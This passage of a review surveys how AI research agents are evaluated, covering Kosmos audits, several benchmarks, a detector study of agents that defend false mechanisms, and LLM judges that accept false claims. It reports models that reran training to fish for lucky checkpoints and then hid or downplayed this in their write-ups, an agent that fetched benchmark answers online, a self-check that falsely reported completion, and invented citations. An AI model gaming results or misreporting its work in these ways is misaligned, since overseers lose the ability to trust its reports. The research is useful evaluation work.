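Even if the correlation held in new cell lines, it would not show that CDO1 regulates anything. The cluster that Kosmos linked to CDO1 is especially prominent in basal-like lines, which represent one subtype of breast cancer. Subtypes differ in the activity of many genes, so CDO1 could be a marker of basal-like cells while something else about them causes the response. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers would have to raise or lower CDO1 activity in otherwise identical cells, irradiate them and see whether the other genes respond differently. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their tests can confirm associations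 but not causes.

### A prostate cancer signature with two different scores

Kosmos also proposed a 12-gene signature for men receiving radiotherapy and hormone treatment for prostate cancer. According to Kosmos, the genes' activity in the tumour predicts how long a patient remains free of biochemical recurrence, a rise in a blood marker that suggests the cancer has returned. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the 12 genes in each of 248 patients and compared this score with scores from 5,000 random sets of 12 genes.

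The first measure was concordance, the share of patient pairs in which the patient who relapsed first had the higher score. It counts only pairs in which it is clear who relapsed first. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The Kosmos signature reached a modest 0.613, but only 1.66% of random signatures scored as high (p = 0.0166).

The second measure was the hazard ratio, which shows how much the risk of recurrence rises with each additional unit of the score. It was 2.46, and an ordinary significance test gave p = 0.007. Yet 37.4% of random signatures had an effect at least as large, so the 12 genes' result was not unusual by this measure.

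The ordinary p-value for the hazard ratio tests whether the score is related to recurrence at all, while the random-gene p-value tests whether these 12 genes predict recurrence better than other genes would. The two p-values can differ greatly in cancer because many genes become more active when cells divide quickly, and fast-growing tumours tend to have worse outcomes. Nusrat and Nusrat cite research from 2011 showing that most random gene signatures are significantly associated with breast cancer outcome. A signature can therefore predict recurrence even if the mechanism proposed for its genes is false.

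Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the Kosmos signature also tracks cell division, but they did not test this. Their results fit the idea poorly. If most genes carried the same signal, random signatures should have predicted recurrence better, but most had a concordance close to 0.5.

The hazard ratios may look ordinary only because of the scores' units. Suppose two scores rank patients identically, but the second is spread over half the range. One unit of the second score then covers twice as much of the difference between patients, so the logarithm of its hazard ratio is twice as large, although it predicts no better. Averages of 12 unrelated genes tend to have a narrow spread because their ups and downs partly cancel, which can give random signatures large hazard ratios. Researchers usually correct for this by first dividing every score by its standard deviation, but Nusrat and Nusrat do not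 describe doing so. Concordance is unaffected by the units because it depends only on how the scores rank patients.

Concordance therefore gives the fairer comparison, and it favours the signature. But if Kosmos selected the 12 genes using these same patients, the signature had an advantage over the random sets. Nusrat and Nusrat say in their abstract that the signature does not capture a prognostic signal, but in their results section they say it captures a genuine one. Testing the unchanged signature on patients from another hospital would be more informative than either measure.

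### Later tests of Kosmos and newer models

The accuracy figures and the radiation audit apply to the Kosmos of November 2025, which White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) now call "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. They give no accuracy figures for the new version, which writes its own code instead of relying on specialised tools and lets scientists discuss the work with it as it proceeds. Soon after the original launch, Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) described Kosmos in *Performance of our Platform Agents* as "extremely difficult to benchmark" because of its complexity.

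*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a later outside test of Kosmos by the developers of a competing system. They had several AI systems build programs that sort variable stars into seven types by how their brightness changes. Kosmos's program had a balanced accuracy (the average across the seven types) of 85.1%. This was higher than the 83.6% of a program based on expert-designed features, and not significantly different from the 86.2% of the developers' own system. They excluded Kosmos from a second task, on the effects of protein mutations, because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. An early run of their own system had also downloaded test data, so they restored an earlier state and blocked further access.

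Queen and colleagues also tested how easily a reviewer can find errors in such reports. They took 50 claims from the Kosmos star project, altered 25 to make the results look better and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to identify the false ones. It caught very few without the underlying notebooks. It did much better with them, but still missed errors when the correct number was hard to find. In one case, the altered report gave the rate at which the program confused two rare types of star as 34% instead of 43%, and the model caught the change in only five of nine attempts. The correct figure was in a notebook's output but not in the main table of results, so a reviewer who follows a citation to the right file may still miss the error.

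These tests cover predictions and record-keeping. Benchmarks of general-purpose models are more relevant to mechanisms. Some measure how well a model can carry out an analysis, and others how well it can interpret one. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) gave models the raw data and a plan of analysis from 20 published biology studies. The best model reproduced 48% of the requested results in August 2026. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the *BixBench3* leaderboard (Edison Scientific, 2026) with 52%. Kosmos is not on the list. A high score would show that a model can follow a plan, but not that it can choose the right analysis or explain the result.

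OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test that requires more judgment. Its 129 problems use simulated biological data, so the true causes are known, and the designers checked that plausible but incorrect analyses lead to wrong answers. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in its more powerful Pro mode, while the older GPT-5 had scored below 5% on the original version of the benchmark. Lex Flagel, an outside reviewer, observed that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, because they were not cautious enough.

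Wan and Zhu (2026), in *TwinLab-Bench*, tested whether models can design their own experiments. They built 52 tasks from the records of real laboratories, including one in which researchers had to work out whether bursts of heat came from a metal film or a silicon crystal. A model requests experiments within a budget, receives results based on the laboratory's data and submits a report. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 40.2. Procedures taken from the laboratories' records averaged 97.8. Opus 5.5's most common error in deciding what to do was to accept a mechanism without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

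## Agents that defend explanations their own data contradict

Some agents defend their mechanism even when their own files contain a result that contradicts it. Harvard physicist Eulig (2026), in *Position*, collected examples by asking agents to tell two kinds of particle apart in a simulated detector. Eulig calls the pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

Evaluations of AI scientists mostly score whether the result is correct. Eulig wants separate scores for whether the stated explanation is correct wherever the agent claims it holds (mechanism fidelity) and whether the agent admits uncertainty and changes its mind when the evidence goes against it (epistemic honesty). GPT-4's pairing of itraconazole with atenolol, for example, had a good outcome in the first screen but poor mechanism fidelity.

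### Muons and electrons in ice

The simulated detector is a single light sensor in glacial ice, like those used in neutrino telescopes. A charged particle that travels through ice faster than light does gives off a cone of Cherenkov light, much as a supersonic aircraft produces a shock wave.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light steadily. The light leaves at about 42 degrees to the track, so the sensor receives direct light from only one short stretch of it. The photons from that stretch arrive almost together. A few others arrive later because the ice scattered them or because they came from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron starts a shower of secondary particles within a few metres. The shower's light goes in many directions and arrives over about 10 nanoseconds, without a sharp front.

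One good way to separate the two is therefore the fraction of photons that arrive right behind the first one:

f(W) = (photons arriving less than W after the first) / (all photons in the event).

A window W of about one nanosecond works best. If five of the 14 photons in a muon event, counting the first, arrive within a nanosecond, f is 5/14, or 0.36.

The standard deviation of the arrival times is a less reliable alternative. When the track passes 10 m from the sensor, muon and electron events have about the same spread, because the muon's sharp front and few late arrivals together are as wide as the electron's broader burst. At 20 and 25 m, the spread is roughly 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muon events.

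### Four prompts and a coding rule

Each agent could run up to six simulations of 50 events. It then worked without human help until it wrote a final report. Eulig gave Claude Opus 4.6 four prompts and ran five episodes with each.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Episodes with a right-looking result and a false mechanism | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The research question and the simulator, with a free choice of distances from 10 to 25 m | 3 of 5 | No agent found a timing measure that worked across the distances |
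| B | The same question, fixed distances of 10, 20 and 25 m, and five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | Three agents fell back on counting photons |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | All five used the measure correctly |
| D | Instructions to compare the early fraction with the spread, and a background text containing a false statement | 1 of 5 | Three agents chose a timing measure that worked |

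Eulig read the final reports and counted one as a false mechanism if it met two conditions. First, the agent's method had to give the claimed result when rerun on the data the agent had presented as evidence. Second, the explanation had to fail, either because the agent's own data contradicted it or because the agent stated it as general after testing only one or two distances. A report that offered a measure without explaining it could not count.

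By this rule, 4 of the 20 main episodes used wrong physics to reach a result that looked right. So did 3 of 8 episodes with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each tried every prompt once. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8, probably because it includes an episode that the paper excludes. In that episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 m, but its own data showed separation barely better than chance, so the result was wrong as well as the physics.

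The share is higher among agents that had to find an explanation themselves. In seven of the 28 episodes, the agent gave no explanation for its final measure, and in another seven, the prompt supplied the correct measure and the reasoning behind it. Of the remaining 14 episodes, seven combined a right-looking result with a false mechanism, one failed on both counts, and six were sound.

These numbers are too small to show how common the problem is. For 4 out of 20, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and Eulig claims only that such failures exist. Eulig also coded the episodes alone, after seeing them. The simulation data are public, however, so others can recompute the measures and dispute individual verdicts.

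The result for prompt B is weaker than it looks, because the five steps removed false mechanisms from Opus 4.6's reports mainly when agents ended up with a measure they did not explain, as four of the five did. All five computed an early fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which are too wide to isolate the sharp front. Two agents worked out that electrons knocked loose by the muon produce late light, which implies a narrow early window, but neither chose one. Both prompt B episodes with the Gemini models contained a false mechanism.

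### A time window that depended on the last photon

Under prompt A, three agents correctly noticed that early light matters, but they measured it badly. They counted the photons in the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photon, instead of using a fixed window such as the first nanosecond.

That window stretches whenever a single photon arrives late. At 10 m, an electron event typically has 114 photons and a muon event 14. Suppose nearly all of the electron event's photons arrive within 15 nanoseconds, but one takes 100. The first quarter of the event then lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains almost all the photons. The muon event has fewer photons, so it is less likely to have one that arrives extremely late. If its last photon arrives after 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts only 5 nanoseconds and can miss much of the light.

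The table compares the average fractions for the two windows. The first three rows use the agents' own events, and the last uses a larger sample from prompts C and D.

| Window | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| First nanosecond | 25 m | 0.42 | 0.43 |

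All three agents took the high electron value at 10 m to mean that a larger share of an electron's light arrives at the front, and they generally attributed this to the electron's compact shower. The first-nanosecond fraction, computed from the same events, shows that muons have the sharper front. The electron value was high because electron events contain more photons. At 25 m, both kinds of event have only about four photons, and the difference between the electron and muon values disappears. In the larger sample, it reverses, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons.

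The agents saw the separation fade with distance and were honest in limiting their claims about where the measure works, but their explanation of why it works was false even at 10 m.

These three episodes are less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The photon times that contradict the explanation were in the agents' files, but none of the agents computed the first-nanosecond fraction, so they never saw a number that refuted it. The stretched window was also a secondary proposal in each report, behind the asymmetry of the arrival times, the number of photons or the median arrival time. A critic could call this an incomplete analysis. In episode 19, by contrast, the agent had printed the contradicting numbers itself.

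### Episode 19

The background text in prompt D claimed that muons should have the wider spread of arrival times, which is true at 20 and 25 m. It also claimed that electrons should have the higher early fraction because their showers are compact. Eulig planted this second claim, which is false, to see whether agents would believe the prompt or the data.

All five Opus 4.6 agents passed this test of honesty by rejecting the false claim. Whenever they computed the first-nanosecond fraction, it was about twice as high for muons as for electrons at 10 and 20 m, and they said that this contradicted the background text.

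One of the five, in episode 19, then chose the spread as its main measure. It argued that muons emit light from many points along the track, which would by itself spread the arrival times by 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread at 10 m was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely above the 6.52 for electrons. It also rejected the early fraction, claiming that the direction of the difference was unreliable, but its table showed a higher early fraction for muons than for electrons at every distance: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 m, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20 m and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25 m.

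Eulig also tested the proposed cause more directly by removing the latest 5% of photons from each event. This should have made little difference if the length of the track caused the spread, but the average muon spread fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds at 10 m and from 11.4 to 5.0 nanoseconds at 25 m. The spread comes from a small number of late photons, and removing them hardly changed the first-nanosecond fraction.

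The three Gemini cases also relied on the spread. Two of them gave fluent but opposite explanations for it, as with the stock-market theories. Under prompt B, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electron showers broaden the arrival times, so electrons should have the wider spread at every distance. Its data agreed at 10 m but showed the reverse at 20 and 25 m. Under prompt D, the same model argued that muons have the wider spread because their tracks are long.

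A false mechanism can also lead an agent to misapply a correct observation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that muons always have the wider spread and classified events at 10 m as muon-like if their spread exceeded 3.79 nanoseconds. In its own data, the average spread at that distance was 5.98 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.27 for muons, so the rule favoured electrons. Eulig accepts that checking outcomes is enough for a classifier used only under the conditions where it was validated. But a scientific explanation usually has to cover untested conditions.

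### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a cheap test for explanations, called a regime-shift check. A regime here is a set of conditions, such as a particular distance from the detector. The check has four steps:

1. Find the agent's explanation of why its measure separates the two groups.
2. Turn the explanation into a prediction with a direction, for a nearby condition that the agent did not use to justify its claim.
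3. Look up the data for that condition, or run one more simulation.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

In episode 19, the explanation predicts that muons will have a much wider spread than electrons at 10 m. The table already listed the two spreads, 6.73 and 6.52, so checking the prediction required no new simulation.

The check flagged episode 19 and the three Gemini cases. It could not flag the three reports with the stretched window. To detect those, someone had to compute the first-nanosecond fraction from the same data. This second method works only if the correct measure is already known, so it is of little use for a new discovery. Together the two methods caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after coding the episodes, and they might do worse on new ones.

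A wrong mechanism can pass the regime-shift check by predicting the right direction at the chosen condition, and a right one can fail it by chance. Over many runs at 25 m, muons have the wider spread, but electrons came out wider in 5 of 26 individual runs of 50 events, so a true prediction would have failed about one time in five. This affected one of the seven cases. Under prompt D, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rule failed at 25 m because of a reversal that disappears in the pooled data. The test with the late photons shows that the model's explanation was still wrong, but it failed the regime-shift check partly by chance. More events per run would reduce such false alarms.

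Eulig would like agents to run the check on themselves before reporting, but a self-check can repeat the agent's mistakes. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of agents working on open research problems, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had completed all its experiments. It based the program on a schedule that left out four runs from its original plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

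### Ignored evidence in eight domains

Eulig's detector is a single problem, so it cannot show whether agents neglect evidence on other problems. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems from eight domains. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

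Some of the problems mainly require an agent to carry out a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require it to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent must identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, watching for precipitates and testing flame colours before the sample runs out. In another, it must reconstruct a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. The best agents came close to full marks on some of the procedural problems. But even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two hypothesis-driven problems, identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

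The team then examined a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and linked related steps. The team could then search for patterns, such as a result that the agent obtained but never used. On 25 traces that human experts also labelled, the experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time.

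| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent obtained evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Some of these numbers are less worrying than they look. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, and the 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which no evidence refuted anything. Agents left evidence unused most often on the procedural problems, in 82% of traces, but they also performed best on those problems, so skipping an intermediate result seems to do little harm there. The 60% on hypothesis-driven problems is more troubling, because an agent can find the right ion or resistor only by using what it measures.

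Ríos-García and colleagues also asked whether better software around the model would help. This software, called a scaffold, formats the prompts, passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. The researchers measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions for each domain, then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs succeeded. Of the variation that the statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the kind and scope of the problem for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

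The language model therefore mattered far more than the scaffold, but the size of the gap depends on which models and scaffolds the team compared. The three models differed widely in ability, while both scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model requested a tool. A scaffold that forced every agent to test its explanation under a new condition, as Eulig proposes, might matter more.

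A further experiment suggests that hints also have limits. The team gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run to continue from. On procedural problems, one or two steps were enough to improve the success rate. On three harder problems (identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning how to synthesise a molecule), agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Agents were also inconsistent when identifying ions and working out structures, with a less than 5% chance of succeeding in every one of four to six attempts.

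### Hidden rules in five invented worlds

An agent that knows the chemistry of silver or mercury may identify an ion partly from memory. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) avoided this by inventing worlds with their own laws. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe five such worlds, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they do not enter future models' training data.

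The agent, Albert, divides the work among several roles. An Explorer makes initial measurements, a Theorist proposes competing hypotheses, a Director chooses one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. The last three repeat these steps until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

In June 2026, results varied considerably between worlds. Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in physics, genetics or ecology. Newer models scored much higher than those of six months earlier.

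The scores show that these models can discover rules they could not have memorised, but not how many false rules they proposed, because ARIA credits each correct rule and deducts nothing for an incorrect one. Rowstron and Chadha point out that a model that finds three rules and invents two plausible but false ones scores the same as a model that finds three and stops. The test therefore measures something like recall and ignores specificity.

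ARIA also reports only the best of three runs in each world. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a single run would have about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. A laboratory has no answer key, so it would not know which of the three theories to believe.

### Better experiments and the problem of noise

The models tested by Eulig and by Ríos-García and colleagues are no longer the most capable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer ones on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. The models were compared with the best attempt at each task by a group of 24 experts, who had the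 same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each participant needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), though it refused one of the eight tasks. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 scored 0.03. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

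The best models no longer lag behind experts in choosing experiments, at least when they can measure their progress with a clear score. Explanations usually have no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though this was too few tasks to rule out chance. TasteVal also rates only the final result, so a model can do well while misunderstanding why its method works.

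The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later disregarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, and a model that skips this step can easily end up proposing an explanation for random variation.

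More time to think may help. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, along with conditions for abandoning an experiment, much as the regime-shift check requires. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

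In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method and write up their findings. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper describing SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. This fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and excluded changes that the task did not permit. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

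The write-ups were more optimistic. When the models made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both models also described in detail how their mechanisms worked, although the mechanisms did very little.

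The transcripts show that the models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye, who have tested only one invention so far, leave open whether the models were deliberately cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

The training data of two newer models probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but did not mention SDPO in its account. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and dropped it after several negative results. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

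### Answers that stayed the same when the data changed

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to episode 19. Zhang and Li altered the data files for 18 multiple-choice questions about data from individual cells. In one version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for instance by deleting a gene. In another, they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance and ran the same agents on every version.

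Agents using Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 gave the correct answer 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. When the data supported a different answer, they gave that answer in only 61% of runs and the original answer in 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra behaved similarly.

In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. It noticed that *PECAM1*, the standard marker, was missing from the file, but answered *PECAM1* anyway because it was "the only option left". Agents gave such answers partly because the format required them to choose an option. When Zhang and Li let them answer that the data were insufficient, Claude agents received less than half as much credit for answers without evidence.

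In most of the runs where the agent kept its original answer, it did not mention any conflict with the data. Keeping the answer can be sensible, since a biologist who saw a file contradict decades of research might suspect the file, but the biologist would report the conflict.

Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter score, which counted a correct answer only if the agent changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was missing, and followed the data when the evidence pointed the other way. The Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41% by this standard. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three on the original data, scored highest at 56%, while Opus 5.5 scored 35% and Sonnet 5 scored 31%. The more capable models seem to have relied more on what they already knew.

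Results with hidden gene names support this interpretation. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every name with a meaningless code. Without data, accuracy dropped from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but with data it barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents had been able to analyse the data even when the names were visible.

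## How well models separate true causal claims from false ones

An AI scientist can propose mechanisms much faster than a laboratory can test them, so developers often ask a language model to decide which ones deserve attention. Such a model, known as an LLM judge, is useful only if it accepts true mechanisms and rejects false ones, but several of the models that researchers have tested accept almost everything.

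### Links that papers reported only later

In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called TruthHypo to test whether models can predict biomedical findings they have not read. They used PubTator 3.0, a database of relations that software extracted from papers, such as a chemical raising the activity of a gene. They treated relations from papers published before 2023 as known and drew the test questions from papers published from 2024 onwards. They dropped every pair of entities that the earlier papers had linked and kept only relations that more than one paper had reported.

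Each question is about a chemical and a gene, a disease and a gene, or two genes. The model picks one of three answers, such as positive correlation, negative correlation or no relation. The two items are linked in 1,350 of the 2,024 questions and not linked in the other 674. An answer counts as truthful if it matches the database, even if the model supports it with a false mechanism.

The table shows each model's results from memory, then its results when given the known relations and pre-2023 papers. Recall and specificity concern only whether a link exists, and the specificities are calculated from the published precision and recall.

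| Model | Correct answers | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43%, then 40% | 98%, then 87% | 5%, then 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52%, then 58% | 87%, then 83% | 40%, then 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59%, then 60% | 84%, then 91% | 59%, then 62% |
| GPT-4o | 62%, then 67% | 70%, then 89% | 80%, then 72% |

The smallest model was barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer for each type of pair, which would be correct 41% of the time. It reported a link for almost every pair. GPT-4o was much more selective, and when it could use only the papers, its specificity rose to 87% while its recall fell to 64%.

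The answer key has weaknesses. "No relation" means only that the database contains no direct link, and some of the missing links may exist but be undiscovered. The date split is also imperfect. The known relations stop at the end of 2022, but the models' training data could include papers from 2023, so a model may have been trained on the first report of a link that other papers confirmed in 2024.

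### Checking a rationale claim by claim

Xiong and colleagues also built KnowHD, a program that checks the reasons a model gives for its hypothesis. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the rationale and the hypothesis into short claims.
2. The program looks for evidence on each claim. It can retrieve up to eight passages from papers published before 2023, known relations between the things that the claim mentions, or both.
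3. A language model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim.

The hypothesis then receives a groundedness score:

groundedness = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims).

If the evidence supports three of four claims, the score is 0.75. GeneAgent, a program that explains what groups of genes do, similarly checks its claims against databases.

Answers with higher groundedness were somewhat more likely to be true. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was correct 61% of the time with both sources, and 73% of the time when its groundedness was above 80%. Having the model write five hypotheses per question and keeping the best-grounded one raised its accuracy across all the questions from 60% to 63%. When the model worked from memory, choosing the most common of its five answers did slightly better than choosing the best-grounded one.

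The evidence from open-ended questions is weaker. Xiong and colleagues gave two experts 54 pairs of hypotheses, one well grounded and one poorly grounded in each pair, and asked which was more likely to be true. The experts chose the well-grounded one 59% of the time, with a reported p-value of 0.027. That p-value corresponds to 108 independent choices, but there were only 54 pairs. If each pair counts once, coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Nobody had tested the hypotheses, so the experts' choices were also only opinions.

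KnowHD can give a new but true mechanism a low score because it searches for support in published work. In the 1950s, such a search would have found some support for the false idea that holes in RNA put amino acids in order, but none for the most important claims of the real mechanism.

A rationale can also reach a false conclusion from mostly true background, as the case for giving encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors did. If four of a rationale's five claims are established facts and the fifth is the new hypothesis, the rationale scores 0.8 whether the hypothesis is true or false.

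A low score may also reflect an incomplete search for evidence. GPT-4o-mini wrote rationales about chemicals and genes from memory, and the same claims scored 45% when checked against known relations, 67% against papers and 74% against both.

Groundedness is therefore better for finding invented facts in an argument than for judging its conclusion. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search and synthesise literature, suggests testing new ideas against papers published after a cutoff date, as TruthHypo does. This is a fairer test of novelty, but it cannot be used to judge a newly proposed mechanism because the later papers do not exist yet.

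### Seventeen medical hypotheses

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge 17 causal claims, such as "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers". The claims came from an analysis of repeat emergency visits by people with diabetes. Four clinicians had reviewed them and found 11 supported and six unsupported.

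Most of the models accepted all 11 supported claims, for a recall of 1.0. Specificity ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so the models rejected between one and three of the six unsupported claims. Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro each rejected only one. Each of these five judged 12 of the 17 claims correctly, one more than it would have by accepting every claim. Llama-4-Maverick did best, with 14 correct.

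GPT-4o's recall of only 0.54 is inconsistent with the 46 papers it cited. At three papers per accepted claim, it must have accepted at least 16 claims, far more than that recall allows.

Six unsupported claims are too few to measure specificity well. A model that rejects one of the six could plausibly have a true rejection rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and one that rejects three could have a rate from 19% to 81%. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to accept the claims, because it told them to imagine they were "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis".

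The models were worse at citing evidence than at judging claims. For each claim it accepted, a model had to cite three papers, with links, abstracts and quotations. Of the 369 papers cited, only 103 existed and only 67 supported the claim they were cited for. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, while none of Mistral's 46 existed. Llama-4-Maverick gave the most accurate verdicts, but only six of its 42 papers were real and only one supported the claim, so a correct verdict did not show that the model had found evidence for it.

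Newer models that cannot search the web still often invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference in passages from biomedical papers. The five models released in 2026 invented a paper in 35% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, at 10%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references.

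Newer models can also err in the other direction, by underestimating how likely a claim is to be true. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 related experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol would rate a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 would do so about 75% of the time. But their stated probabilities were generally too low, and by a standard measure of forecast error they did no better than always answering 50%.

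Training on questions of this kind improved a smaller open model's performance. It then ranked the true hypothesis above the false one 82% of the time, and its probabilities were much more accurate. But when Igoe and colleagues trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not carry over, although its overall level of confidence was still appropriate.

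### When true mechanisms are rare

The models in the medical study look better than they would in a search for new mechanisms, because 11 of the 17 claims were true. A model that accepts every claim is right 65% of the time on that list. If only 10 of 100 proposed mechanisms are true, the same model is right 10% of the time.

Let π be the share of proposals that are true, r the judge's recall and s its specificity. The share of accepted proposals that are true is

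πr / [πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)].

The table applies this to 100 proposals, 10 of them true, and a judge with a recall of 1.0.

| Specificity | True mechanisms accepted | False mechanisms accepted | Share of accepted mechanisms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 10 | about 75 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 4 or 5 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 10 | about 1 | 92% |

The judge has a specificity of 0.17, meaning it rejects only 17% of false mechanisms, so its approval raises the chance that a mechanism is true from 10% to only 12%. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes a similar argument about generative AI, building on John Ioannidis's claim that most published research findings are false. If false findings look as convincing as true ones, selecting the convincing ones does not raise the share that are true.

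Specificity matters more than recall here because there are nine false mechanisms for every true one. If only one proposal in 100 were true, a model with a specificity of 0.95 would still accept about five false mechanisms for each true one.

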